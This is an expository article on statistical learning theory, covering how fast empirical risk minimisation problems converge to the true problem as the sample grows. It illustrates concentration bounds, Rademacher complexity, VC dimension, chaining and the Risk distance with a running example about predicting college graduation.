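# How fast sample-based learning problems converge to the true problem as the sample grows

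## What is an empirical learning problem, and how can its distance from the true one be measured?

In supervised learning, a program uses past examples to choose a rule for predicting a response from an input. The rule should predict new cases well, but the program cannot compute directly how well it will do so, because that depends on the probability distribution that produces the cases, which is unknown in practice. The program therefore works on a substitute problem, in which a finite sample of examples replaces the distribution. Statistical learning theory studies, among other things, how fast the substitute problem approaches the original as the sample grows, and which features of the problem determine that speed.

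### The true problem and the empirical problem

Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, define a supervised learning problem as a list of five parts, P = (X, Y, η, ℓ, H). X is the space of inputs and Y is the space of responses. The data distribution η is a probability distribution on pairs (x, y). The loss function ℓ assigns a non-negative penalty ℓ(h(x), y) to the prediction h(x) when the true response is y. H is a set of predictors, which are functions from X to Y with finite expected loss. The problem does not include a procedure for choosing a predictor, so learners with different algorithms can face the same P.

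We will use one of their examples throughout. A college wants to predict whether a student will graduate from the student's high school grade average x₁ and score x₂ on the ACT, an American admissions test. The response is 1 if the student graduates and 0 otherwise. The predictors are linear rules, which predict 1 when ax₁ + bx₂ ≥ c and 0 otherwise, so each rule splits the plane of scores along a straight line. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

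The risk R(h) of a predictor h is its expected loss under η. For the college, it is the probability that the rule misclassifies a randomly drawn student. The best achievable risk B(P) is the smallest risk over H (strictly the infimum, since a minimum may not exist). Mémoli and colleagues call it the constrained Bayes risk, because the classical Bayes risk is the minimum over all functions from X to Y, not just those in H. The difference between the two is the approximation error. If the true boundary between likely and unlikely graduates is curved, a straight line cannot match it, however many students the college observes.

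Now suppose the college has records of n past students, drawn independently from η. The empirical measure η_n is the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each record. Replacing η by η_n and leaving the other four parts alone gives the empirical problem P_n = (X, Y, η_n, ℓ, H). The risk of a predictor in this problem is its empirical risk, the average loss on the sample:

R_n(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(x_n), y_n)]

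x₁, …, x_n stand for the n students' inputs. For the college, R_n(h) is the fraction of past students that the rule h gets wrong, and B(P_n) is the lowest such fraction that any line achieves. P_n is random because a different n students would give a different problem.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) solves P_n exactly by choosing a predictor ĥ with the lowest empirical risk. The excess risk, R(ĥ) − B(P), measures how well ĥ does in the true problem. Hajek and Raginsky (2019), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, also call this the estimation error. It can shrink as n grows, while the approximation error stays the same.

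A problem is realizable if some predictor in H has zero risk. For the college, that would require a line that separates every graduate from every other student. Students with identical scores often have different outcomes, so the college's problem is almost certainly not realizable. The agnostic setting doesn't assume realizability, and the learner only tries to bring its risk close to B(P), however large that is. Hajek and Raginsky trace the modern algorithmic form of the realizable setting to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984 and the agnostic one to David Haussler in 1992. They also show how noise can turn a realizable problem into an agnostic one. If a line determines every outcome and chance then flips each outcome with probability 0.1, a rule that disagrees with the line on a share d of students has risk 0.1 + 0.8d. The original line is still the best rule, with a risk of 0.1.

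### From one predictor to all of them

The simplest comparison between P_n and P uses a single predictor that the college fixed before it saw any data. Suppose the predictor's true error rate is 0.2. Each past student is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability 0.2, and the empirical error rate is the fraction of n tosses that land on "wrong". Its standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n) = 0.4/√n, which is 0.04 at n = 100 and 0.004 at n = 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the standard deviation ten times smaller.

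Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that does not depend on the true error rate. For any loss between 0 and 1, the probability that R_n(h) and R(h) differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 95% confidence, the gap is therefore below 0.136 at n = 100 and below 0.0136 at n = 10,000. These margins are wider than two standard deviations because they hold for every possible error rate, including 0.5, where the noise is greatest.

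Neither calculation applies to the predictor that ERM selects. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, separates two sources of randomness here: the sample average fluctuates, and the function whose loss the learner averages itself depends on the sample. Among many lines, some fit the past students better than they deserve, and minimisation favours exactly those. The standard remedy is to control all predictors together through the uniform deviation

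Δ_n = sup over h in H of |R_n(h) − R(h)|

This is the largest gap between risk and empirical risk anywhere in H. Two inequalities follow from it in a few lines. By definition, every h in H satisfies

R(h) − Δ_n ≤ R_n(h) ≤ R(h) + Δ_n

Taking the infimum over H throughout gives B(P) − Δ_n ≤ B(P_n) ≤ B(P) + Δ_n, so replacing the distribution with the sample changes the best achievable risk by at most Δ_n.

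For the excess risk of ERM, compare ĥ with any other predictor h:

R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(ĥ) + Δ_n ≤ R_n(h) + Δ_n ≤ R(h) + 2Δ_n

The outer steps use the definition of Δ_n, once at ĥ and once at h, and the middle step holds because ĥ minimises the empirical risk. Since h was arbitrary, R(ĥ) − B(P) ≤ 2Δ_n. The argument doesn't use probability. Hajek and Raginsky derive the result from the general fact that if two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, a minimiser of one comes within 2ε of minimising the other. The first step, R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(ĥ) + Δ_n, is useful by itself because it holds for a predictor chosen by any algorithm, and the college can compute R_n(ĥ) from its records.

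The bound 2Δ_n can be very loose. Suppose the college considers only 1,000 rules and one of them is perfect. A rule with true error above ε makes no mistakes on n students with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. ERM returns a rule with no mistakes on the sample, so the probability that its true error exceeds ε is at most 1,000·(1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 990 students are enough. Using the bound 2Δ_n instead requires Δ_n ≤ 0.005, and guaranteeing that with Hoeffding's inequality for all 1,000 rules at once takes about 212,000 students.

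A sharper estimate of Δ_n would not close this gap. If just one of the 1,000 rules has a true error rate of 0.2, Δ_n is at least as large as that rule's fluctuation, which is typically around 0.4/√n. ERM discards the rule after a few dozen students, but the rule's fluctuation still counts towards Δ_n.

### Different speeds within one problem

Because 2Δ_n is only an upper bound, the uniform deviation does not determine how fast the other quantities converge. Even the best achievable risk and the excess risk can converge at different rates.

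*On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Minimum Empirical Risk* (Westerhout, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sets of losses that obey a central limit theorem uniformly (Donsker classes), the error in the best achievable risk, scaled as √n·(B(P_n) − B(P)), converges to a limiting distribution. When one predictor is uniquely best, and under some regularity conditions, this limit is normal with the variance of that predictor's own loss. If the best line has an error rate of 0.2, then at n = 10,000 the lowest error rate on the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.004, the same as for a rule fixed in advance. The expected value of B(P_n) never exceeds B(P), because minimizing over predictors favors those that happen to do well on the sample.

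The excess risk and the minimiser can converge at different rates, as Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005) showed for classification in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*. Suppose the college uses a single score and predicts graduation above a threshold a. Suppose also that the chance of graduating rises smoothly with the score and crosses one half at a*, the best threshold. Moving the threshold a distance t from a* changes the predictions only for students with scores in between. Their share is proportional to t, and each is nearly as likely to graduate as not, so the excess risk grows only like t². The sampling noise in comparing the two thresholds comes from the same students and is of order √(t/n). ERM cannot reliably distinguish the thresholds until t² exceeds √(t/n), which happens when t is of order n^(-1/3). The threshold therefore converges at rate n^(-1/3) and its excess risk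 at rate n^(-2/3). Mohammadi and van de Geer extend the n^(-1/3) rate to linear rules in several scores, under smoothness conditions.

If the chance of graduating instead jumps at a*, say from 0.3 to 0.7, the excess risk grows like t. The same balance then gives a convergence rate of 1/n for both the threshold and the excess risk.

| Quantity | Smooth crossing | Jump from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
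| Empirical risk of one fixed rule | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/2) |
| Uniform deviation Δ_n | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/2) |
| Best achievable risk | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/2) |
| Excess risk of ERM | n^(-2/3) | 1/n |
| Location of the minimiser | n^(-1/3) | 1/n |

In both columns the college finds a nearly optimal threshold sooner than it can measure how good that threshold is. With a smooth crossing and a million students, and leaving constants aside, the excess risk is of order 0.0001 and the uncertainty about the error rate of order 0.001. (The conditions for such fast rates come later.)

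The minimiser of the empirical risk need not converge, even when its excess risk goes to zero. Mohammadi and van de Geer describe a case in which response 1 is more likely only for scores in a middle band, but the rule has a single threshold. For certain distributions, two thresholds tie for the lowest risk, one at the lower edge of the band and the other at the top of the whole range. The learned threshold can then be near either one, however large the sample. A small excess risk guarantees a small distance only if the risk rises as predictors get further from the best one. For squared loss and a convex set H, van der Laan shows that the excess risk is at least the mean squared difference between a predictor's outputs and those of the best predictor h₀. If the excess risk is of order n^(-1/2), the root-mean-square distance from h₀ is therefore at most of order n^(-1/4).

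Mémoli and colleagues use the Risk distance to measure how far the empirical problem P_n as a whole is from the true problem P. This distance matches the data and predictors of the two problems as well as possible and records the remaining mismatch in losses. In the journal version of their article, they leave open how fast P_n converges to P in this distance.

### What a rate statement contains

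A typical rate has the form C·n^(-α). The exponent α determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error. Halving the error takes twice the data when α = 1, four times as much when α = 1/2 and eight times as much when α = 1/3. The constant C depends on all the other factors, such as the size of H, the noise level and the number of input variables. At realistic sample sizes, C can matter more than α.

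Because the sample is random, a rate must also be probabilistic. It can bound the expected error, or it can bound the error with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen δ. Van der Laan prefers explicit high-probability bounds to the common notation O_P(n^(-α)), which means that for each δ the bound holds with some constant beyond some sample size, but specifies neither. For the uniform deviation Δ_n, the choice between bounding the mean and bounding with high probability matters little, because Δ_n is unlikely to be far above its mean. With losses between 0 and 1, replacing one student changes Δ_n by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality Δ_n exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). At n = 10,000, Δ_n is less than 0.0123 above its mean with probability at least 95%.

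A rate that must hold for all distributions at once can be much slower than a rate for one fixed distribution. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning requires a sample size that works for every distribution in a given family. Suppose H contains two rules that often disagree and whose true error rates differ by γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, ERM picks the worse rule with probability at most exp(−nγ²/2), so its expected excess risk is at most γ·exp(−nγ²/2). For any fixed distribution, this bound falls exponentially in n. But the worst-case distribution can depend on n, with γ near 1/√n. ERM then picks the worse rule with a probability that does not vanish as n grows, and the worst-case excess risk is of order n^(-1/2).

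Both statements are correct, but they answer different questions. The constant in the exponential rate depends on γ, which the college does not know, so the college cannot tell how large the sample must be before the fast decline begins. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) proves that, for a fixed distribution, ERM in agnostic binary classification has only three possible rates: e^(-n), faster than n^(-1/2) by an unspecified margin, or arbitrarily slow.

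Some convergence results give no rate. A set of loss functions has the Glivenko–Cantelli property with respect to η if Δ_n goes to zero with probability 1, and it has the property universally if this holds for every distribution. The name comes from a classical theorem about a single real variable, such as the ACT score. Let F(t) be the true share of students who score at most t, and F_n(t) the share in the sample. The theorem guarantees that the largest gap between the two curves goes to zero, but it gives no rate. *On the impact of measure pre-conditionings on general parametric ML models* (2024) also gives a sharper result: when F is continuous, √n times the largest gap converges to a known distribution, that of the largest distance from zero reached by a Brownian bridge (a random path fixed at zero at both ends). The formula for this distribution implies that the gap is below about 1.36/√n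 in 95% of large samples. The Glivenko–Cantelli property alone would allow the gap to shrink like 1/log n, which falls only from 0.11 at ten thousand observations to 0.07 at a million.

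## How fast does the empirical risk approach the true risk for all predictors at once?

When H is finite, the union bound extends Hoeffding's inequality from one predictor to the uniform deviation Δ_n, by adding up the probabilities of an error of ε or more over the N predictors in H. For losses between 0 and 1,

P(Δ_n ≥ ε) ≤ 2N·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

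Δ_n ≤ √(log(2N/δ) / (2n))

Suppose the college compares 1,000 rules on 10,000 students and wants 95% confidence. Then log(2N/δ) = log(40,000) ≈ 10.6, and Δ_n is at most about 0.023. The margin for a single rule was 0.0136, so going from one rule to a thousand widens it by about 70%. With a million rules, the margin would be 0.030.

N has so little effect because the probability of a large error falls exponentially in nε², so a slightly larger ε offsets many more predictors. Hajek and Raginsky derive this exponential bound by applying Markov's inequality to exp(sD), where D is the sum of the n deviations from the mean and s is a positive number. Independence turns the expectation of exp(sD) into a product of n factors. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1, and choosing the best s gives Hoeffding's bound. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance, which is at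 most 1/4 for such losses, and bounds the probability of a large error by 1/(4nε²) for each predictor. With 1,000 predictors, the resulting margin is 0.71, which is too large to be useful for an error rate.

Because the dependence is logarithmic, the number of quantities whose errors are bounded together can also grow with the sample. Van der Laan gives the example of a histogram. Suppose the college sorts students into K bands by score and predicts the average college grade within each band. Each average uses about n/K students, so its squared error is typically of order K/n. The largest squared error over all K bands is of order (K log K)/n.

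The union bound counts two lines at nearly the same angle as two separate chances of failure, even though they misclassify nearly the same students. For the set of all lines, N is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### Replacing the true risk with a second sample

The infinitely many lines produce only finitely many patterns of predictions on any n students. The union bound doesn't apply directly to these patterns, because two lines that agree on the whole sample can have different true risks. Symmetrisation avoids this problem by removing the true risk from the calculation. Rakhlin's lecture notes, *Mathematical Statistics* (2024), present the argument with a "ghost sample", a second set of n students whom the college never observes.

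Let R′_n(h) be the average loss of h on the ghost sample. Its expected value is R(h). Averaging over the ghost sample before taking the largest gap can only make the result smaller, by Jensen's inequality, so

E Δ_n ≤ E sup over h of |R_n(h) − R′_n(h)|

Write ℓ_i(h) for the loss of h on the i-th real student and ℓ′_i(h) for its loss on the i-th ghost student. The gap on the right is the average of the n differences ℓ_i(h) − ℓ′_i(h). Exchanging the i-th real student with the i-th ghost student reverses the sign of the i-th difference for every h at once. Since both students come from the same distribution, the exchange leaves the expected value unchanged. The same holds if a fair coin decides each exchange, which amounts to multiplying the i-th difference by a random sign σ_i, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Splitting the real and ghost terms then gives

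E Δ_n ≤ 2·Rad_n(H), where Rad_n(H) = E sup over h of |(1/n)·[σ₁ℓ₁(h) + … + σ_nℓ_n(h)]|

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) describes the Rademacher complexity, Rad_n(H), as a measure of how well the losses can correlate with random signs on a sample. According to the paper, a set of predictors that cannot fit random noise has a small gap between empirical and true averages. For a single predictor, Rad_n is at most 1/√n. If H can produce every pattern of zeros and ones as losses, then for any signs some predictor has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so Rad_n is about 1/2 however large n is.

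Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of such complexities and of estimates that depend on the data. The college could estimate Rad_n from its own records, because it can generate the signs itself. Adding McDiarmid's inequality turns the bound on the mean into one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Δ_n ≤ 2·Rad_n(H) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

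The symmetrisation bound is tight up to a constant factor and a term of order n^(-1/2). Rakhlin proves a converse, which for losses between 0 and 1 is Rad_n(H) ≤ 2·E Δ_n + 1/√n. So if the Rademacher complexity falls more slowly than n^(-1/2), the expected uniform deviation falls at the same rate as the complexity.

### Counting patterns

With the n students fixed, only the signs are random. If the predictors in H produce S different patterns of losses on these students, the supremum in Rad_n is a maximum over S averages. Each average has exponential tails, like an average of coin tosses, and the finite class lemma in Hajek and Raginsky bounds the expected maximum by √(2·log(2S)/n). When the loss is 0 or 1, each pattern of losses corresponds to one pattern of predictions because the responses are known, so S is also the number of prediction patterns.

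For rules with a threshold on a single score, the pattern depends only on where the threshold falls among the students' scores. If n students have different scores, this allows n + 1 patterns out of a conceivable 2^n.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, extends this count to other sets of rules. H shatters a set of points if its rules can label them in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Threshold rules have d = 1, because no threshold predicts graduation for the weaker of two students but not for the stronger. The college's lines have d = 3, because they can label three points that form a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen ways. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral,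 and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that a set of rules with VC dimension d produces at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d

patterns on n ≥ d points, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. Once n exceeds d, the count stops doubling with each new point and grows only like a power of n. For lines and 10,000 students, the sum is about 1.7 × 10¹¹, while 2^10,000 has more than 3,000 digits.

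Substituting the count into the finite class lemma gives a rate of √(d·log n/n), but the numerical guarantees are weak. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound on Δ_n is about 0.10 for threshold rules and 0.16 for lines, compared with 0.023 for a fixed list of 1,000 rules. Much of this weakness comes from the proof, because symmetrisation doubles the complexity and the finite class lemma treats overlapping patterns as unrelated. Chaining, a finer argument, removes the logarithm and gives Rad_n(H) ≤ C·√(d/n), where the constant C depends on neither n nor H.

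No better power of d or n is possible for all distributions. To see this for d ≥ 2, take d points that H shatters, let the data distribution put probability 1/d on each, and let every response be 0. The risk of a rule is then the share of the points on which it predicts 1. By chance, the sample contains some points more often than expected, and because H shatters the points, one rule predicts 1 on exactly these. Each point's share of the sample has a standard deviation of about 1/√(dn). Adding up the excess over all overrepresented points gives an expected gap of about 0.4·√((d − 1)/n) when n is much larger than d. The problem is realizable and ERM learns it quickly, so the example limits the uniform deviation and not the excess risk. (Localisation, which compares only predictors close to the best one, exploits that difference.)

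If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no uniform rate. For any n, H shatters some set of m points with m far larger than n. If these points are equally likely and every response is again 0, some rule in H predicts 0 on every point in the sample and 1 on all the others, so its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is at least 1 − n/m. Rakhlin warns that the VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. The rules that predict 1 when sin(ax) ≥ 0 have a single parameter a, but their VC dimension is infinite.

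### Threshold rules: an infinite set with almost no extra error

For thresholds on a line, a more direct method gives a much better result than counting patterns. Let F(t) again be the true share of students who score at most t, and F_n(t) the share in the sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses to build confidence bands, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

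sup over t of |F_n(t) − F(t)| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.014. Hoeffding's inequality gives exactly the same margin for one threshold fixed in advance, so covering all thresholds at once does not widen the margin.

The error rate of a threshold rule is the sum of two shares: graduates who score below the threshold, and other students who score at or above it. Each share changes in only one direction as the threshold moves, so the inequality applies to each separately. Allowing a failure probability of 2.5% for each gives Δ_n ≤ 0.030, which is still less than a third of the 0.10 from counting patterns.

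The original inequality dates from 1956 and had an unspecified constant. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant in 1958, and Massart proved it in 1990 with a mild restriction on the failure probability. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removed the restriction from the one-sided version. The proof also shows why an infinite set of thresholds adds so little to the bound. Suppose k students in the sample score at most t. The number who score at most a lower value s then follows a binomial distribution with k trials and success probability F(s)/F(t). As the threshold moves down the scale, a suitable exponential function of F_n(t) is therefore a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. This martingale is non-negative and has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it exceeds 1/δ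 at one given threshold is at most δ. Doob's maximal inequality gives the same bound for its maximum over all thresholds, so the proof needs no union bound.

Reeve also obtains a tighter margin where F is close to 0 or 1. At n = 10,000, with 95% confidence, the sample share exceeds the true share by at most 0.012 at every threshold. If we consider only thresholds that at most 1% of students fall below, the margin is about 0.0025.

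This argument depends on the order of the real line. Lines in the plane and most other sets of predictors have no such order, so they require a method that uses only the distances between predictors.

### One finite net

A general method is to replace H with a finite set of representatives. An ε-net H_ε is a subset of H such that, for every predictor in H, some member of H_ε has a loss within ε of that predictor's loss on every possible record. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such net. Replacing H with a finite H_ε in P changes the best achievable risk, B(P), by at most ε.

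Take any h in H and its nearest representative g. Moving from h to g changes the true risk by at most ε and the empirical risk by at most ε. The uniform deviation over H is therefore at most 2ε larger than over the net, and the finite bound from the start of this section gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_n ≤ 2ε + √(log(2N(ε)/δ) / (2n))

The first term is the net error and the second is the sampling error. A finer net reduces the first but increases the second. Kakade's *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* states a bound of this form and takes its smallest value over all ε.

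Whether two thresholds are close depends on how the data are distributed. Rakhlin therefore places a grid of thresholds at the quantiles of the distribution, so that equal shares of students fall between neighbouring thresholds. A fixed finite grid would not work for every distribution, since all the students might score between two neighbouring grid points. With n slices, moving a threshold to the nearest grid point changes the share of students on either side of it by at most 1/n, and the total error is of order √(log n/n).

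After symmetrisation the sample is fixed, so we can measure the distance between two predictors as the root-mean-square difference between their losses on the n records. Suppose the college predicts the probability of graduation with a function h that never decreases as the score rises, and the loss is |h(x) − y|. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, counts such functions by dividing the vertical scale into about 1/ε levels. Recording which of the n students a function first reaches each level at describes the function to within ε. There are at most about n^(1/ε) such descriptions, so log N(ε) is at most about (1/ε)·log n.

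With one net, the sampling error is of order √(log n/(εn)). Balancing this against ε gives ε = (log n/n)^(1/3), which is 0.024 for a million students, ignoring constants. This estimate is much larger than the true order because a single net handles similar predictors inefficiently.

### Chaining over all scales

In a fine net, most predictors have many close neighbours. If the empirical risk of one predictor is accurate, a neighbour's empirical risk can be wrong only by the fluctuation in the small difference between their losses. The union bound over a single net does not use this fact and counts each of the N(ε) predictors as a new source of error with full variance.

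Chaining uses a sequence of nets at scales 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Let h_j be the representative of h in the net at scale 2^(-j). The loss of h is the loss of h₀, plus the change from h₀ to h₁, plus the change from h₁ to h₂, continuing down to the finest net, plus a small remainder. By the triangle inequality, the change at step j has size at most 3·2^(-j). The number of different changes at that step is at most N(2^(-j))², the number of pairs of representatives. The finite class lemma then bounds the largest fluctuation at step j by

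6·2^(-j)·√(log N(2^(-j)) / n)

Large changes occur only between coarse nets, where there are few pairs, and the numerous pairs in fine nets have small changes. Adding up the steps and replacing the sum with an integral gives Dudley's bound, which Kakade states as follows. For every δ ≥ 0, now a smallest scale and no longer a probability,

Rad_n(H) ≤ 4δ + (12/√n)·∫ from δ to ∞ of √(log N(ε)) dε

For the increasing functions, √(log N(ε)) is √(log n) times ε^(-1/2). The integral of ε^(-1/2) from 0 to 1 is 2, so the rate improves from (log n/n)^(1/3) to √(log n/n). With a million students, the rate is 0.004 instead of 0.024, again ignoring constants.

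Chaining also removes the logarithm from the rate for sets with finite VC dimension. The Sauer–Shelah count grows with n, and it treats two rules as different even if they disagree on only one student. Haussler's theorem counts only rules that are at least a given root-mean-square distance apart. It bounds N(ε) by C^d · d · (1/ε)^(2d), where the constant C doesn't depend on the sample or its size. The chaining integral is then at most a constant times √d, which gives a rate of √(d/n).

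A bound with a better rate can be weaker at a given sample size. When the predictions on the sample form a space of dimension k, Kakade obtains 2·√(k·log n/n) from a single net and about 10.6·√(k/n) from chaining. The chaining bound is smaller only when n exceeds roughly two trillion.

Covering numbers on the sample are random, so a bound that holds for every distribution needs a limit on them that holds for every sample. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes such a limit exists to apply Dudley's integral to infinite-dimensional sets of predictors.

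### The change at p = 2

For many nonparametric sets of predictors, log N(ε) grows like ε^(-p) as ε shrinks, where the entropy exponent p is larger for richer sets. With a single net, the sampling error is √(ε^(-p)/n), and setting it equal to ε gives a rate of n^(-1/(2+p)).

With chaining, the bound is of order

δ + n^(-1/2)·∫ from δ to 1 of ε^(-p/2) dε

If p < 2, the integral converges to 2/(2 − p) as δ goes to 0. The rate is then n^(-1/2), as for a single predictor, and the richness of H affects only the constant, which grows without bound as p approaches 2.

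If p > 2, the integral diverges at small scales and is of order δ^(1−p/2). The best δ balances the two terms:

δ = n^(-1/2)·δ^(1−p/2), so δ^(p/2) = n^(-1/2), and δ = n^(-1/p)

The rate is therefore n^(-1/p). At p = 2 the integral is log(1/δ), and the bound is of order log n/√n.

The change comes from the sum over nets, in which step j contributes about 2^(-j)·2^(jp/2)/√n. For p < 2, these contributions shrink as the nets get finer, so most of the error comes from the few large differences between predictors. For p > 2, they grow, so most of the error comes from the huge number of predictors that differ only slightly.

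| Growth of log N(ε) | Rate from one net | Rate from chaining | At n = 1,000,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1/ε) | √(log n/n) | n^(-1/2) | 0.0037 and 0.001 |
| ε^(-1) | n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/2) | 0.01 and 0.001 |
| ε^(-2) | n^(-1/4) | log n/√n | 0.032 and 0.014 |
| ε^(-4) | n^(-1/6) | n^(-1/4) | 0.1 and 0.032 |

*Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes* (Mendelson, 2002) established the transition using the fat-shattering dimension, which adapts the VC dimension to real-valued functions. At scale ε, this dimension is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given a reference level so that, for every combination of "above" and "below", some function in H lies at least ε above or below the levels accordingly. If the dimension grows like ε^(-p) with p > 2, then for every n there is a sample on which the Rademacher complexity is of order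 n^(-1/p). A central limit theorem holds uniformly over H for every distribution when p < 2, but not when p > 2.

For a particular distribution, convergence can be faster than n^(-1/p). Kur and Rakhlin (2021), in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*, measure covering numbers under the true distribution instead of on the worst possible sample. For convex sets of bounded functions, they study Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs in Rademacher complexity with normal variables. When p > 2, it lies between n^(-2/(2+p)) and n^(-1/p), and both rates can occur, up to logarithmic factors. For p = 4, these rates are n^(-1/3) and n^(-1/4). For convex functions of d variables with bounded slope, p is d/2 and the slower rate holds. Their complexity on a fixed set of n inputs is of order n^(-2/d) when d > 4, and n^(-1/2) when d < 4.

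The exponent p can also be misleading when it comes from only one bound on N(ε). Consider linear functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩, where w and x are vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions. Rakhlin shows that log N(ε) is at most d·log(1 + 2/ε), and also at most a constant times ε^(-2), whatever d is. The first bound gives a rate of √(d/n), which is 10 for a million variables and 10,000 observations, too large to be useful. The second gives a rate that doesn't depend on d. A direct calculation gives an even better bound here. The largest value of ⟨w, v⟩ over all such w is the length of v, so the Rademacher complexity of these functions is the expected length of (1/n)·[σ₁x₁ + … + σ_nx_n]. Because the signs are independent, this is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 at n = 10,000.

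This bound applies to the predictions, and the contraction principle extends it to the losses. Hajek and Raginsky prove that if the loss changes by at most M times as much as the prediction, then the complexity of the losses is at most M times that of the predictions, provided complexity is defined without the absolute value. The principle does not apply to the college's loss of 0 or 1, because that loss jumps when a prediction crosses the threshold.

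### Unbounded and heavy-tailed losses

All the bounds so far assume losses between 0 and 1. If losses lie between 0 and M instead, every margin is M times as wide. But if the college predicts its graduates' incomes and the loss is the absolute error, a few very high incomes can produce losses far above the rest, and no useful M exists.

If the losses have finite variance, the empirical risk of one fixed predictor still converges at rate n^(-1/2). But its deviations may not have an exponential tail, and without one, the logarithmic dependence on the number of predictors may not hold. Take 1,000 predictors whose losses are independent. Each has a loss of 7,071 with probability 5 in a billion and a loss of 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 1/4, the most that a loss between 0 and 1 can have. In a sample of 10,000, the probability that at least one predictor has a large loss is about 5%. A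 single large loss raises that predictor's empirical risk by 7,071/10,000 ≈ 0.71. Chebyshev's inequality gave the same margin earlier for 1,000 rules, so a bound on the variance alone cannot guarantee a much smaller one.

A condition on all predictors together makes it possible to bound the uniform deviation again. The envelope of H is the largest loss that any predictor in H has on a given record. Rakhlin describes how the envelope's root mean square can replace the bound of 1. If p < 2 and covering numbers are measured relative to the envelope, the expected uniform deviation is at most a constant times the envelope's root mean square divided by √n. In the example with 1,000 predictors, each predictor has a root-mean-square loss of 0.5, but the envelope's root mean square is about 16. The rate is still n^(-1/2), with a much larger constant.

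When the loss has infinite variance, the error shrinks more slowly than n^(-1/2). Suppose that for one predictor the probability of a loss above t falls like t^(-q), with q between 1 and 2. The largest of n losses is typically of order n^(1/q), because each loss exceeds that level with probability about 1/n. It contributes n^(1/q)/n = n^(-(1−1/q)) to the average. The smaller losses add noise of the same order. Their variance, cut off at n^(1/q), is of order n^((2−q)/q), and dividing by n and taking the square root gives n^(-(1−1/q)). The error is therefore of order n^(-(1−1/q)), which is n^(-1/3) for q = 1.5. The exponent 1−1/q goes to 0 as q approaches 1, below which the expected loss is infinite.

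One such predictor in H is enough to slow the uniform deviation to this rate. If the variance is finite, a learner can recover exponential confidence for each predictor by using a median of means, which splits the sample into blocks, averages the losses in each block and takes the median of those averages. But a learner that minimises this median instead of the empirical risk is no longer solving P_n.

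## How fast does the whole empirical problem approach the true problem?

The uniform deviation Δ_n compares average losses one predictor at a time, so it can miss large differences between problems. Suppose two colleges each consider two rules, and all four error rates are 20%. At the first college, both rules misclassify the same students. At the second, whenever one rule misclassifies a student, the other classifies that student correctly. The risks agree exactly, but the Risk distance between the two problems is 0.2.

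### The Risk distance

Mémoli and colleagues compare two problems P and P′ by matching them in two ways. A coupling γ matches the data: it is a joint distribution whose marginals are η and η′, and it specifies how much of each kind of record in P goes with each kind in P′. A correspondence C matches the predictors: it is a set of pairs (h, h′) in which every predictor of either problem occurs at least once. For each pair of predictors, the mismatch is the average difference between their losses on matched records. The Risk distance takes the worst pair, and then the best choice of both matchings:

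d_R(P, P′) = inf over γ and C of sup over (h, h′) in C of E_γ |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ′(h′(x′), y′)|

If the college has a single rule, with losses 0 and 1, we only need to choose the coupling. The best coupling matches errors with errors as far as possible and leaves a fraction |R_n(h) − R(h)| unmatched. For a rule with an error rate of 0.2 and 10,000 students, this fraction is about 0.003 on average.

With many rules, the same coupling has to work for all of them. The obvious correspondence between P and P_n pairs each rule with itself. This gives a mismatch of at least Δ_n, because the average absolute difference between losses is at least the absolute difference between the average losses. Other correspondences can bring the distance below Δ_n. Suppose the college has only two rules, "everyone graduates" and "nobody graduates", and that 45% of all students graduate but 55% of the sample did. If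 we match graduates with non-graduates and pair each rule with the other one, every loss agrees. The Risk distance is therefore zero, even though Δ_n is 0.1 and the rule that does better on the sample does worse on the full population.

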